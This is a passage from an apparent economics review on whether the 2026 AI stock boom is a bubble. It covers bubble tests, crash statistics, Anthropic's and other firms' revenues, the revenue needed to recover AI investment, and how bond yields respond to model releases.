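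They then tried to remove the technology's contribution from actual prices. They estimated how the Nasdaq had moved with investment in information technology (IT), productivity and patents from 2006 to 2019, and used this relationship to predict the index for 2020–2025. The gap between the actual and predicted index showed no explosive growth, with a test statistic of −0.275 against a 10% critical value of 1.81. On average, the index was about 17% below the prediction. When they repeated the test for the dot-com years, the gap grew explosively from December 1999 to March 2000, but this result was significant only at the 10% level and disappeared when they changed the estimation years.

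The prediction behind this apparently reassuring result about AI depends heavily on investment. In the estimates for 2006–2019, a doubling of IT investment goes with a Nasdaq 4.4 times as high. In the estimates for 1975–1990, used for the dot-com boom, the same doubling raises the index by only 37%. If companies are now building too many data centres, the excess raises the share prices that the newer estimates predict.

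The test can miss a bubble if high share prices also raise IT investment. Suppose overoptimism raises the Nasdaq by 20% and leads firms to invest 5% more in IT. The predicted index then rises by 11%, which leaves a gap of only 8%. If firms invested 9% more, the bubble would leave no gap. Chen and colleagues recognise this problem and conclude that an explosive gap is strong evidence of a bubble, but that the absence of one proves little. Even before they adjusted for technology, they found no explosive growth in the Nasdaq during the AI boom, so the index had none for technology to explain.

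Their results for individual firms are more informative. When they adjusted for each firm's revenue and research spending per share, the explosive signals at Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet disappeared. Nvidia's price had risen explosively, but roughly in line with its business. The tests do not establish whether Nvidia's revenue will last. Tesla's signal remained. A new signal appeared for Apple, probably because revenue and research spending explained only 41% of the variation in its share price.

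### Combining several indicators

Since each method has its own weakness, Wang and Chen propose using five kinds of evidence together:

| Evidence | What to measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to AI | revenue, spending and suppliers connected to AI | firms exaggerate their use of AI in marketing |
| Fundamental value | cash flows under several scenarios | small changes in assumptions change the answer a lot |
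| Price dynamics | explosive growth in prices and valuation ratios | fundamentals can be explosive too |
| Hype | news coverage, searches, fund flows and share issues | attention may be a response to real news |
| Payback on investment | whether AI revenue covers equipment and running costs | nobody knows how long chips will stay useful |

For price dynamics they recommend both the explosive-growth tests and the log-periodic power law, a formula that physicists working on crashes developed:

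$$\ln p(t) = A + B(t_c-t)^m + C(t_c-t)^m\cos\left[\omega\ln(t_c-t)-\phi\right]$$

The price accelerates towards a critical date *t<sub>c</sub>*, with increasingly rapid swings. If *m* is 0.5, *B* is −1 and we ignore the swings, the price multiplies by 2.7 between four years and one year before the critical date, and by 2.7 again in the final year. A crash is most likely at the critical date, but it may not happen. The formula has so many adjustable parameters that it can fit price paths that turn out to be harmless, and its estimates can change with the period chosen.

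Wang and Chen sort each part of the AI industry into one of four classes: buildout, boom, bubble risk or fragile bubble. They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They suspect a bubble more in private model developers, application firms with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects than in the profitable firms that supply chips and computing.

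Wang and Chen reach their verdict by judging existing evidence. They give the five kinds of evidence no numerical weights, set no cut-offs between the classes, and leave the statistical work to later studies. Two analysts could therefore follow their framework and classify the same firm differently.

The framework is also hard to apply in practice because explosive-growth tests need a long series of market prices, which private developers and start-ups don't have. Anthropic, which listed in November 2026, has far too short a history. Researchers have therefore mostly tested the large, profitable firms that Wang and Chen worry about least. Sarkar and Wells found most of their explosive prices among chip and infrastructure firms.

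### Whether steep price rises predict crashes

A simpler approach is to count how often crashes follow booms. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2019) found that 21 of 40 American industries, or 53%, crashed within two years of a steep rise in their stock prices. By comparison, Advisor Perspectives' *Is it possible to identify bubbles* (2017) puts the chance of such a crash in a randomly chosen two-year period at 14%.

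A crash becomes more likely as the boom gets bigger. According to AdvisorAnalyst's *Can You Predict Bubbles?* (2017), the chance of a crash was 20% after a price rise of 50%, 53% after 100%, and 80% after 150%. In 17 of the 21 crashes, the industry's stocks lost at least 20% in a single month, so an investor who waited for the fall to begin could lose a lot before getting out.

Yet selling after a steep rise did not improve returns on average, because the industries that kept rising made up for those that crashed. Greenwood and colleagues improved their forecasts by including other features of the boom, such as volatility, trading volume, new share issues and the path of the price. A boom is more worrying when companies issue many new shares, and there have been record listings over the past year.

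With only 40 episodes, the true chance of a crash could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 68%, even if the episodes were independent. Industries often boom together, so the actual range is wider.

*Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) extends Greenwood and colleagues' industry data to 2024 and replicates their findings on separate data from 1871 to 1938. It nevertheless concludes that bubbles are "extremely rare", because it counts a boom as a bubble only if the crash wipes out the earlier gains. An industry whose stock prices double and then fall 40% has crashed by Greenwood and colleagues' definition, but its prices are still 20% above where they started.

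Greenwood and colleagues found that a further boom was no more likely after a steep price rise, but AdvisorAnalyst's *Stock Market Bubbles Are Rarer Than You Think*, a summary of the newer study, reports that both crashes and further booms become more common. Neither study supports applying the 53% figure to a single company such as Nvidia, since both cover whole industries or the market.

### The joint-hypothesis problem

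To show that a share is overpriced, a researcher has to estimate its fundamental value, which requires assuming what return investors demand. The economist Eugene Fama has long argued that every test of whether markets price shares correctly is therefore also a test of that assumption. If the test fails, either the market or the assumption could be wrong. Wang and Chen accept that their framework also has this problem.

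Whether a share looks overpriced can depend on the return that investors are assumed to require. A share that pays a constant $4 a year is worth $50 at a required return of 8%, so a price of $60 looks 20% too high. If investors actually require only 6.7%, $60 is the correct price.

A falling required return can even imitate a bubble's acceleration. Suppose it drops by one percentage point at a time while the dividend stays at $4:

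| Required return | Fundamental value | Increase from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | $50.00 | – |
| 7% | $57.14 | 14% |
| 6% | $66.67 | 17% |
| 5% | $80.00 | 20% |

The price rises faster at each step, although the required return falls steadily and the company's business doesn't change. Chen and colleagues assume a constant required return in their main model, and show that fundamental value rises even more steeply if a new technology lowers that return. Investors who buy AI shares as insurance against losing their wages might accept a lower return. Data on interest rates limit how much a lower required return can explain for the market as a whole, because it has to come from either a lower safe interest rate or a smaller reward for risk.

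## Whether revenues, profits and interest rates fit the models

Share prices alone can't show whether AI companies are overvalued. The companies' accounts show what they earn, which can be compared with what their valuations require. Bond yields provide separate evidence of how much growth investors expect.

### What AI developers earn

Anthropic's accounts are the most useful, because the company has no business outside AI and had to publish them before its listing in November. Its revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* (Peck, 2026). Revenue then reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to press reports collected in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026), and $17 billion in the third quarter alone.

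In early October, Bernstein and Cummings (2026) calculated in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* that Anthropic had lost $1.76 for each dollar of revenue in 2025 and OpenAI $1.60, more than double the rate at Uber in 2016. By then, Anthropic's losses had shrunk as its revenue grew. Its operating loss in the first half of 2026 was $693 million, or about four cents per dollar of revenue. But the company swung back to an operating loss in the third quarter as its costs jumped, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

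Anthropic's widely quoted net loss of $104 billion in nine months is a poor guide to how its business is doing. Most of the loss comes from convertible notes (debts that lenders can exchange for shares) and similar contracts. If a lender can exchange a $100 note for shares that are now worth $300, the company records a $200 loss even though it has paid nobody. Anthropic's reported losses grew because investors valued the company more highly.

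Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion at an annual rate. In *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*, Dina (2026) gives a market value of $1.6 trillion at the end of the first trading week, or about 24 times that revenue. On the earlier assumptions, the $1.5 trillion listing price requires an annual profit of $195 billion in ten years. At the 23.7% profit margin that Bernstein and Cummings used for the listing, Anthropic would need revenue of about $820 billion, which is 12 times the current level and requires growth of 28% a year for a decade.

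Growth of 28% looks modest for Anthropic, whose third-quarter revenue was 1,127% higher than a year earlier, but the yearly figure doesn't show that growth has slowed. Peck reports that the company's run rate, a projection of yearly revenue from recent sales, had already passed $65 billion in the second quarter. If that figure is comparable with third-quarter revenue, revenue hardly grew between the end of the second quarter and the third. Run rates can overstate revenue, so the slowdown was probably milder than this suggests.

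OpenAI hasn't published comparable accounts. It had reduced its target for a private valuation to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

### Suppliers' profits and customers' returns

Nvidia made $184 billion of after-tax operating profit in twelve months. That isn't enough to show that AI is already profitable, because the profit comes largely from companies that hope to earn money from AI later.

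Suppose a chip maker spends $40 on making chips and sells them to a cloud company for $100. The chips last five years, and in the first year they bring in $10 after running costs. The chip maker reports a profit of $60. The cloud company spreads the $100 over five years, so it records an expense of $20 in the first year and reports a loss of only $10. Together they report a profit of $50, although they have spent $40 and received $10 from outside the industry.

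*Don't Look Up*, a sceptical blog post about AI finance, quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, as saying that margins in the industry are "higher the further you get from the end user". The most profitable companies therefore depend on the least profitable ones being able to grow or raise money.

Cloud companies are in between. Their revenue is growing fast. In the first quarter of 2026, Google Cloud grew by 63%, Microsoft's Azure by 40% and Amazon's AWS by 28%, according to *This Obviously is an AI Bubble. The Math Says So*, an investment newsletter. But some of their largest customers are AI developers that rely on investors' money. *Don't Look Up* cites a Bloomberg estimate that OpenAI provided at least 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue in the financial year 2026. OpenAI's contribution was $24.1 billion, so Microsoft's total AI revenue was at most about $34 billion.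 Its capital expenditure that year was several times as large.

Oracle is in the weakest position of the big spenders. Fortune (2026), citing the technology writer Ed Zitron, reports that it had negative cash flow of $23.7 billion in its financial year 2026, nearly $130 billion of debt and $260 billion of commitments for leases that had not yet begun. Much of this spending is to fulfil a $300 billion contract with OpenAI.

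### Competition from cheaper models

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, doubts that AI developers can keep their customers as Google and Facebook did. In a conversation recorded on 12 November and published by Krugman (2026) in *bubbel trubbel*, he pointed out that people can easily switch chatbots, and that a chatbot will even help them do it. He also argued that as models improve, older ones become good enough for most purposes. In September, he had told the Harvard Gazette that being first would matter only in some areas of AI (Sweet, 2026, *Who’ll win AI race?*).

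Some customers are already economising. According to Bernstein and Cummings, AT&T and other large firms are using more open models. *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026) describes companies that have limited their spending or combined expensive models with cheaper Chinese ones. One company reportedly spent $500 million on Anthropic's models in a single month, which helps explain the interest in alternatives.

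Anthropic's revenue still grew twelvefold in a year when cheaper models were available. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of it came from customers who pay by usage, so they could have moved much of their work elsewhere fairly quickly. Evidently many thought the better model was worth the price. But the third quarter fits Furman's concern, since growth slowed and computing costs eliminated the profit. One quarter isn't enough to tell whether competition was the cause.

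### The Bernstein-Cummings revenue gap

Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, and Ryan Cummings, his colleague at Stanford, first argued in October 2025 that AI was in a bubble. In September 2026, they estimated in *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX had spent about $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and earned $277 billion of revenue from it, a gap of about $920 billion.

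The companies need much more than $920 billion in revenue, because it also has to cover running costs and compensate investors for waiting. Bernstein and Cummings estimate that the companies need $2.4 trillion over the next six years to recover only their cost of capital, and $3.8 trillion to earn as much as they do on their existing businesses.

Their method takes spending as given and solves for revenue. In simplified form,

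$$\sum_{t=1}^{6}\frac{m\,R_t}{(1+r)^t} = S - m\,R_0$$

where *S* is past spending, *R*<sub>0</sub> is the revenue already earned, *R<sub>t</sub>* is revenue in year *t*, and *m* is the fraction of revenue left after running costs. Round numbers come close to their results. Let *m* be 60% and *r* 9%, and start from AI revenue of about $183 billion in 2026, which is roughly what their comparisons imply. Past revenue has then covered $166 billion of the $1.2 trillion. To recover the rest in six years, revenue must grow by about 23% a year, and it adds up to $2.4 trillion. With a required return of 21%, revenue must grow by 37% a year, and the total is $3.8 trillion.

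Growth of 23–37% a year seems achievable for companies whose cloud sales are growing that fast. Bernstein and Cummings describe the same required growth as a 13- to 45-fold increase. The lower end of that range appears to compare six years of required revenue with one year of actual revenue, which overstates the increase. Six more years of revenue at the 2026 level would total $1.1 trillion.

But slow, steady growth may bring in revenue too late. Bernstein and Cummings stress that the companies expect their chips to earn money for only five or six years. On the path with 23% growth, more than a quarter of the revenue arrives in 2032, when chips bought in 2024 would be eight years old. For the equipment to pay for itself sooner, Bernstein and Cummings think the companies need revenue of $520–850 billion in the next year alone, about three to four and a half times their 2026 revenue.

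The companies also plan to spend far more. The table compares several estimates of the revenue required. Interest.co.nz reports the estimate by David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia. The investor Tunguz's estimate assumes a 60% margin and 5% borrowing costs.

| Estimate | Spending to recover | Required revenue | Revenue per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and Cummings, spending so far | $1.2 trillion | $2.4–3.8 trillion over six years | $2.00–3.20 |
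| Bernstein and Cummings, 2026–2030 | $5.7 trillion | $13.1–18.7 trillion over ten years | $2.30–3.30 |
| Cahn, 2026 | $750 billion | $1.5 trillion over the equipment's life | $2.00 |
| Tunguz | $431 billion | $180 billion a year for five years | $2.10 |

In October, Bernstein and Cummings noted that several analysts had independently put the required revenue at $2.4–3.0 trillion a year by 2030. Their agreement is limited evidence for the figure, because the analysts use similar methods and start from the same spending plans. They still disagree about current AI revenue. The October article describes the requirement as five to six times current revenue, which implies that current revenue is about $500 billion, while the September article implies $183 billion for the six companies. The difference may come from whether AI revenue includes, for example, the extra advertising revenue a company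 earns by using AI to choose better advertisements.

Revenue of $2.4–3.0 trillion equals 7.5–9.4% of American GDP today, although foreign customers would pay part of it. The AI sector is about that size in Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario, the lowest of their three. So Bernstein and Cummings conclude that managers are mistaken, while Wachter and Wachter conclude from the same investment plans that AI has become much more productive. Both conclusions fit the spending data, but revenue data over the next two years could show which is right.

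### Gensler and Storm

Gary Gensler, an MIT economist who used to head the American financial regulator, told CNN in November that "it's already a bubble". According to Landymore, he pointed to the money going into AI infrastructure, which some estimates put at $800 billion a year. High spending by itself is weak evidence of a bubble, because companies would also spend heavily if the technology were about to pay off.

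Company forecasts are better evidence of excess. Landymore reports that SpaceX, which now also presents itself as an AI company, told investors it might eventually make $26.5 trillion from AI, about four fifths of American GDP.

Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, makes the most sweeping case. In December 2025, he argued in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI* (Storm, 2025) that adding more data and chips cannot produce general intelligence and that the data-centre bubble would burst. Four months later, in *Russell’s Teapot* (Storm, 2026), he listed four signs that the bubble had reached its peak: AI firms were running short of cash, a price war was developing, private credit was in trouble, and energy costs and interest rates were rising.

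Storm's financial warnings have held up better than his view of the technology. The falls in Oracle's and CoreWeave's shares and bonds fit his concern about debt, and Furman shares his concern about competition. But Storm cites the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects, in which the best AI had completed 2.5% of the work successfully. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic also nearly broke even in the first half of 2026, which fits poorly with Storm's claim that AI developers are "light-years away" from profit.

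Storm's evidence on productivity is stronger. He cites a survey of 6,000 firms in which about 80% saw no measurable effect of AI on employment or productivity over three years. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues also found only a small effect on total productivity so far, and thought the recent rise in productivity growth had earlier causes.

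Predicting the turning point is harder than finding reasons for concern. Storm put the peak in April, but Nvidia's shares peaked in October. Bernstein and Cummings themselves report that AI shares rose more than 25% in the year after they first called the boom a bubble.

### The case for current prices

Carollo and colleagues found that most firms use AI little or not at all. This lack of adoption worries Storm, but investors who defend AI valuations can point out that it leaves room for revenue to grow. Factories took decades to make good use of electricity because they had to rearrange their work around it. If AI follows a similar course, large gains could still follow today's small ones.

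Goldman Sachs holds a similar view. Peck reports that the bank found AI revenues still below what the big spenders need to break even, but was more optimistic that these companies would eventually get a return. Cummings also thinks that "trillions of dollars of profits" will be available, but too late to justify the investment. The disagreement is therefore largely about when the profits will arrive, and a ten-year delay can more than halve the value of shares.

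Some share prices were not high relative to current profits even before the autumn. Storm reports that Microsoft's price-earnings ratio had dropped below 20 in early 2026, its lowest since 2016, and that Nvidia's had fallen back to its level before ChatGPT. Investors paying 20 times earnings would get a 10% annual return if profits grew just under 5% a year forever, so they can justify that price without expecting AI to transform the economy. The profits are the weak point, because Nvidia's depend on its customers' investment, and Microsoft's would be lower if its chips wore out sooner than its accounts assume.

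The case for Anthropic relies more on growth. Its valuation requires revenue to grow by 28% a year, and revenue has recently grown many times faster. If revenue doubles in 2027 and again in 2028, it needs to grow by only about 15% a year over the following eight years. This calculation could still be too optimistic, since it assumes a profit margin far above any Anthropic has achieved.

### Why Furman and Krugman hesitated

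Furman said in November that he changes his mind from day to day about whether AI is a bubble. His main reason to suspect one is that customers can easily switch between AI models. His own record counts against that suspicion. In April 2017, he decided that Tesla was a bubble because investors valued it above Ford and General Motors, although it made fewer than 100,000 cars a year. Its shares have since risen by about 2,000%. He keeps his savings in a fund that holds shares from all over the world, so he isn't betting against AI.

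He also thinks a small chance of enormous success could justify Anthropic's price. If the company had a 6.5% chance of being worth $60 trillion in ten years and would otherwise be worthless, it would be worth $1.5 trillion today at a 10% return. This is an extreme case of the effect of uncertainty in Pástor and Veronesi's models. But $60 trillion is nearly twice American GDP, and a government might not let shareholders keep so much. The argument is also hard to test, since someone can defend almost any price by assuming a larger payoff.

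Paul Krugman, a Nobel laureate in economics, called himself "surprisingly uncertain" in the same conversation. He recalled that the big spenders in the dot-com boom captured few of the gains, but he saw none of the popular enthusiasm of the 1990s, when bars showed financial news instead of sport. Bernstein was more confident and called AI "probably a bubble".

Eleven days later Krugman sided with Bernstein, though he was less confident than he had been about the housing bubble in 2005. *Pop! Goes the Bubble* (Krugman, 2026) relies on the Buffett indicator, the total value of American shares divided by GDP, which at the end of September was well above its dot-com peak. AI-related companies made up almost half of the S&P 500 by value.

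A high Buffett indicator, the ratio of stock market value to GDP, doesn't prove a bubble. It equals profits as a share of GDP multiplied by the price investors pay for each dollar of profit, so it also rises if income moves from workers to shareholders. Krugman accepts this but argues that today's AI companies are unlikely to capture the future profits, because open Chinese models offer most of the performance at a fraction of the cost. That is a serious argument, but he could have made it just as well on 12 November. The main news since then was that prices had fallen, which is weak evidence of a bubble.

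### What faster growth should do to interest rates

Bond yields offer a test that doesn't depend on any company's profits. Expected growth raises interest rates by giving people less reason to save, and so does a risk of extinction. In a standard model, the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is roughly

$$r \approx \rho + \gamma g + h$$

where *ρ* is impatience, *γ* is risk aversion, *g* is expected growth in consumption, and *h* is the yearly chance of an event that makes savings pointless, such as human extinction or unlimited abundance. If *γ* is 2 and expected growth rises from 2% to 5% a year, the real rate should rise by six percentage points. Uncertainty works in the other direction, since people save more when they are unsure of their future income.

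Chow and colleagues use this reasoning to infer what investors believe about transformative AI, and find that countries with faster growth tend to have higher real interest rates. Long-term inflation-protected bonds in the United States yielded 2.7% in May 2026, so investors evidently don't expect explosive economic growth soon. AI companies could still have high valuations without such growth, but their profits would have to come mostly at the expense of other companies or workers.

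### Andrews and Farboodi's study of model releases

If AI progress raises expected growth, yields should rise when a developer releases an impressive model. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that yields fell instead. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

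Bond yields change every day for many reasons, and the releases are often close together, so Andrews and Farboodi used all the releases at once to estimate how yields typically moved on each trading day before and after a release. They added up these movements over 15 or 30 trading days on either side. To see how often chance would produce similar results, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years.

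Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The decline usually began 10–15 trading days before an AI model's release, perhaps because outside experts already had access to some models.

Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases using forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. After 17 releases, forecasters expected general AI sooner than before, and after 13 they expected it later. The table gives the probability of such large changes on random dates, corrected for the number of bonds tested.

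| Releases | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| 17 that brought the forecast forward | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 13 that pushed it back | 97.6% | 74.4% |

The declines are therefore concentrated around good news about AI progress. A stricter test, which keeps the release dates and shifts the bond data in time, gives weaker results of 3% and 12% for the 17 releases. The declines remain when the researchers leave out any one, two or three releases, but they sometimes lose statistical significance.

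The standard model implies that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. These estimates are hard to believe if the effects last, because thirty such releases would have lowered expected growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year while investors were paying record prices for AI shares. It seems more likely that the model is missing something.

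### Other explanations for falling yields

In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung and Paron start from the same puzzle but think this explanation leaves out the government's finances. They suggest that investors may not be lowering their growth forecasts. Faster growth would bring in more tax and make American government debt safer, so investors would accept a lower yield on it. Wachter and Wachter allow for a similar effect. However, Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against an American default, which should have become cheaper if the debt had become safer.

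Caballero's explanation is that AI moves income to wealthy owners, who save more of it. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which builds on an early version of Andrews and Farboodi's work, offers some support. It found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones. This fits Caballero's explanation if closed models concentrate the gains among a few owners, who save more, while open models spread them, but the study doesn't establish that this is why yields moved.

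The investment firm PIMCO reached a similar result with a simpler method. It added up the changes in one long-term real interest rate on 43 days when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek released a significant model. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that the rate rose by about one percentage point overall after January 2023, falling by about one point on the release days and rising by two points on all other days. PIMCO thinks AI may keep rates down for some years by encouraging cautious saving and improving public finances, even if it eventually raises growth.

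These results are compatible with the general rise in yields, because AI news may push rates down while government borrowing, inflation and demand for capital push them up by more. Data-centre construction adds to that demand but doesn't jump on the day of a release, so these studies would miss its effect.

### The fall in share prices

AI shares fell steeply in the autumn of 2026. In October, Alphabet lost half a trillion dollars of market value in a day after reporting slower growth in search advertising than investors expected. *The AI Bubble* (Baker, 2026) reports that by 23 November, Oracle's shares had fallen 48% since the start of the year, CoreWeave's 45%, Intel's 39% and Nvidia's 33%. Nvidia had lost more than $2.5 trillion since its October peak. In the previous week, Meta fell 12.6%, Alphabet 10.3%, and Microsoft and Amazon more than 7% each. Xinhua reported another drop on 4 December,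 which left the Nasdaq Composite about 12% below its October record.

Dean Baker, an economist who has long called AI a bubble, thinks the bubble is deflating. But he also gives ordinary reasons for Nvidia's fall, including the likely loss of sales to Chinese front companies and regulators' interest in its financing deals.

The learning models explain the falls most easily, because in them a modest downward revision to expected long-run growth is enough to cause a large fall. Alphabet's advertising growth and Anthropic's third-quarter costs were both bad news about profits. But some bad news accompanies almost any fall, so the models' flexibility is also a weakness.

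Anthropic's first two weeks on the market seem to fit the disagreement models better. The shares opened at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They then fell below the offer price and rebounded by a third, although the company published no quarterly results in that time. It had also just raised $119.5 billion from investors, and in the disagreement models a large new supply of shares lowers prices. Market-wide news could also have moved the price, and insiders' later sales will be a clearer test.

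In Hirano and colleagues' model, a rational bubble should end with a lasting loss of productivity. No such loss has occurred, and American output and AI revenue both kept growing in the third quarter. In Caballero's model, share prices fall after both successful and failed booms, so investment matters more than prices. The big spenders were still raising their investment plans in October. If they keep to those plans after the fall in prices, the capital boom is not over.

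Share prices also support the concern about debt. Shares in Oracle and CoreWeave, which rely heavily on borrowing, fell further than shares in Nvidia, which has large profits. Baker reports that Oracle's bonds now have yields typical of risky companies.

| Model | Prediction | Observation by early December 2026 | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment reveals productivity (Wachter and Wachter) | AI revenue catches up with investment; real rates rise slightly | Revenue is growing fast but far below requirements; real rates are higher, but fall around model releases | Partial |
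| Rational bubble in a steady economy (Tirole) | Interest rate no higher than growth | Safe real yield of 2.7% in May; expected growth of 2.3% | Poor |
| Technology bubble (Hirano and colleagues) | Shares crash when productivity falls back | Shares fell while output grew | Poor |
| Learning (Pástor and Veronesi) | Large price moves after news about profits | Falls followed weak news from Alphabet and Anthropic | Good, but hard to refute |
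| Disagreement (Harrison and Kreps) | Prices exceed every holder's own valuation and fall as share supply grows | Anthropic's price swung by a third without new results, after record share sales | Suggestive |
| Speculative growth (Caballero) | High investment and interest rates during the boom, lower share prices afterwards | Investment plans rose and share prices have fallen | Good so far; later investment will decide |
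| AI shares as insurance (Chen) | AI shares gain when progress threatens wages | Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting response in Nvidia's shares to model releases | Weak |
| Debt makes a fall worse | Heavily indebted companies fall most | Oracle and CoreWeave fell more than Nvidia | Good |
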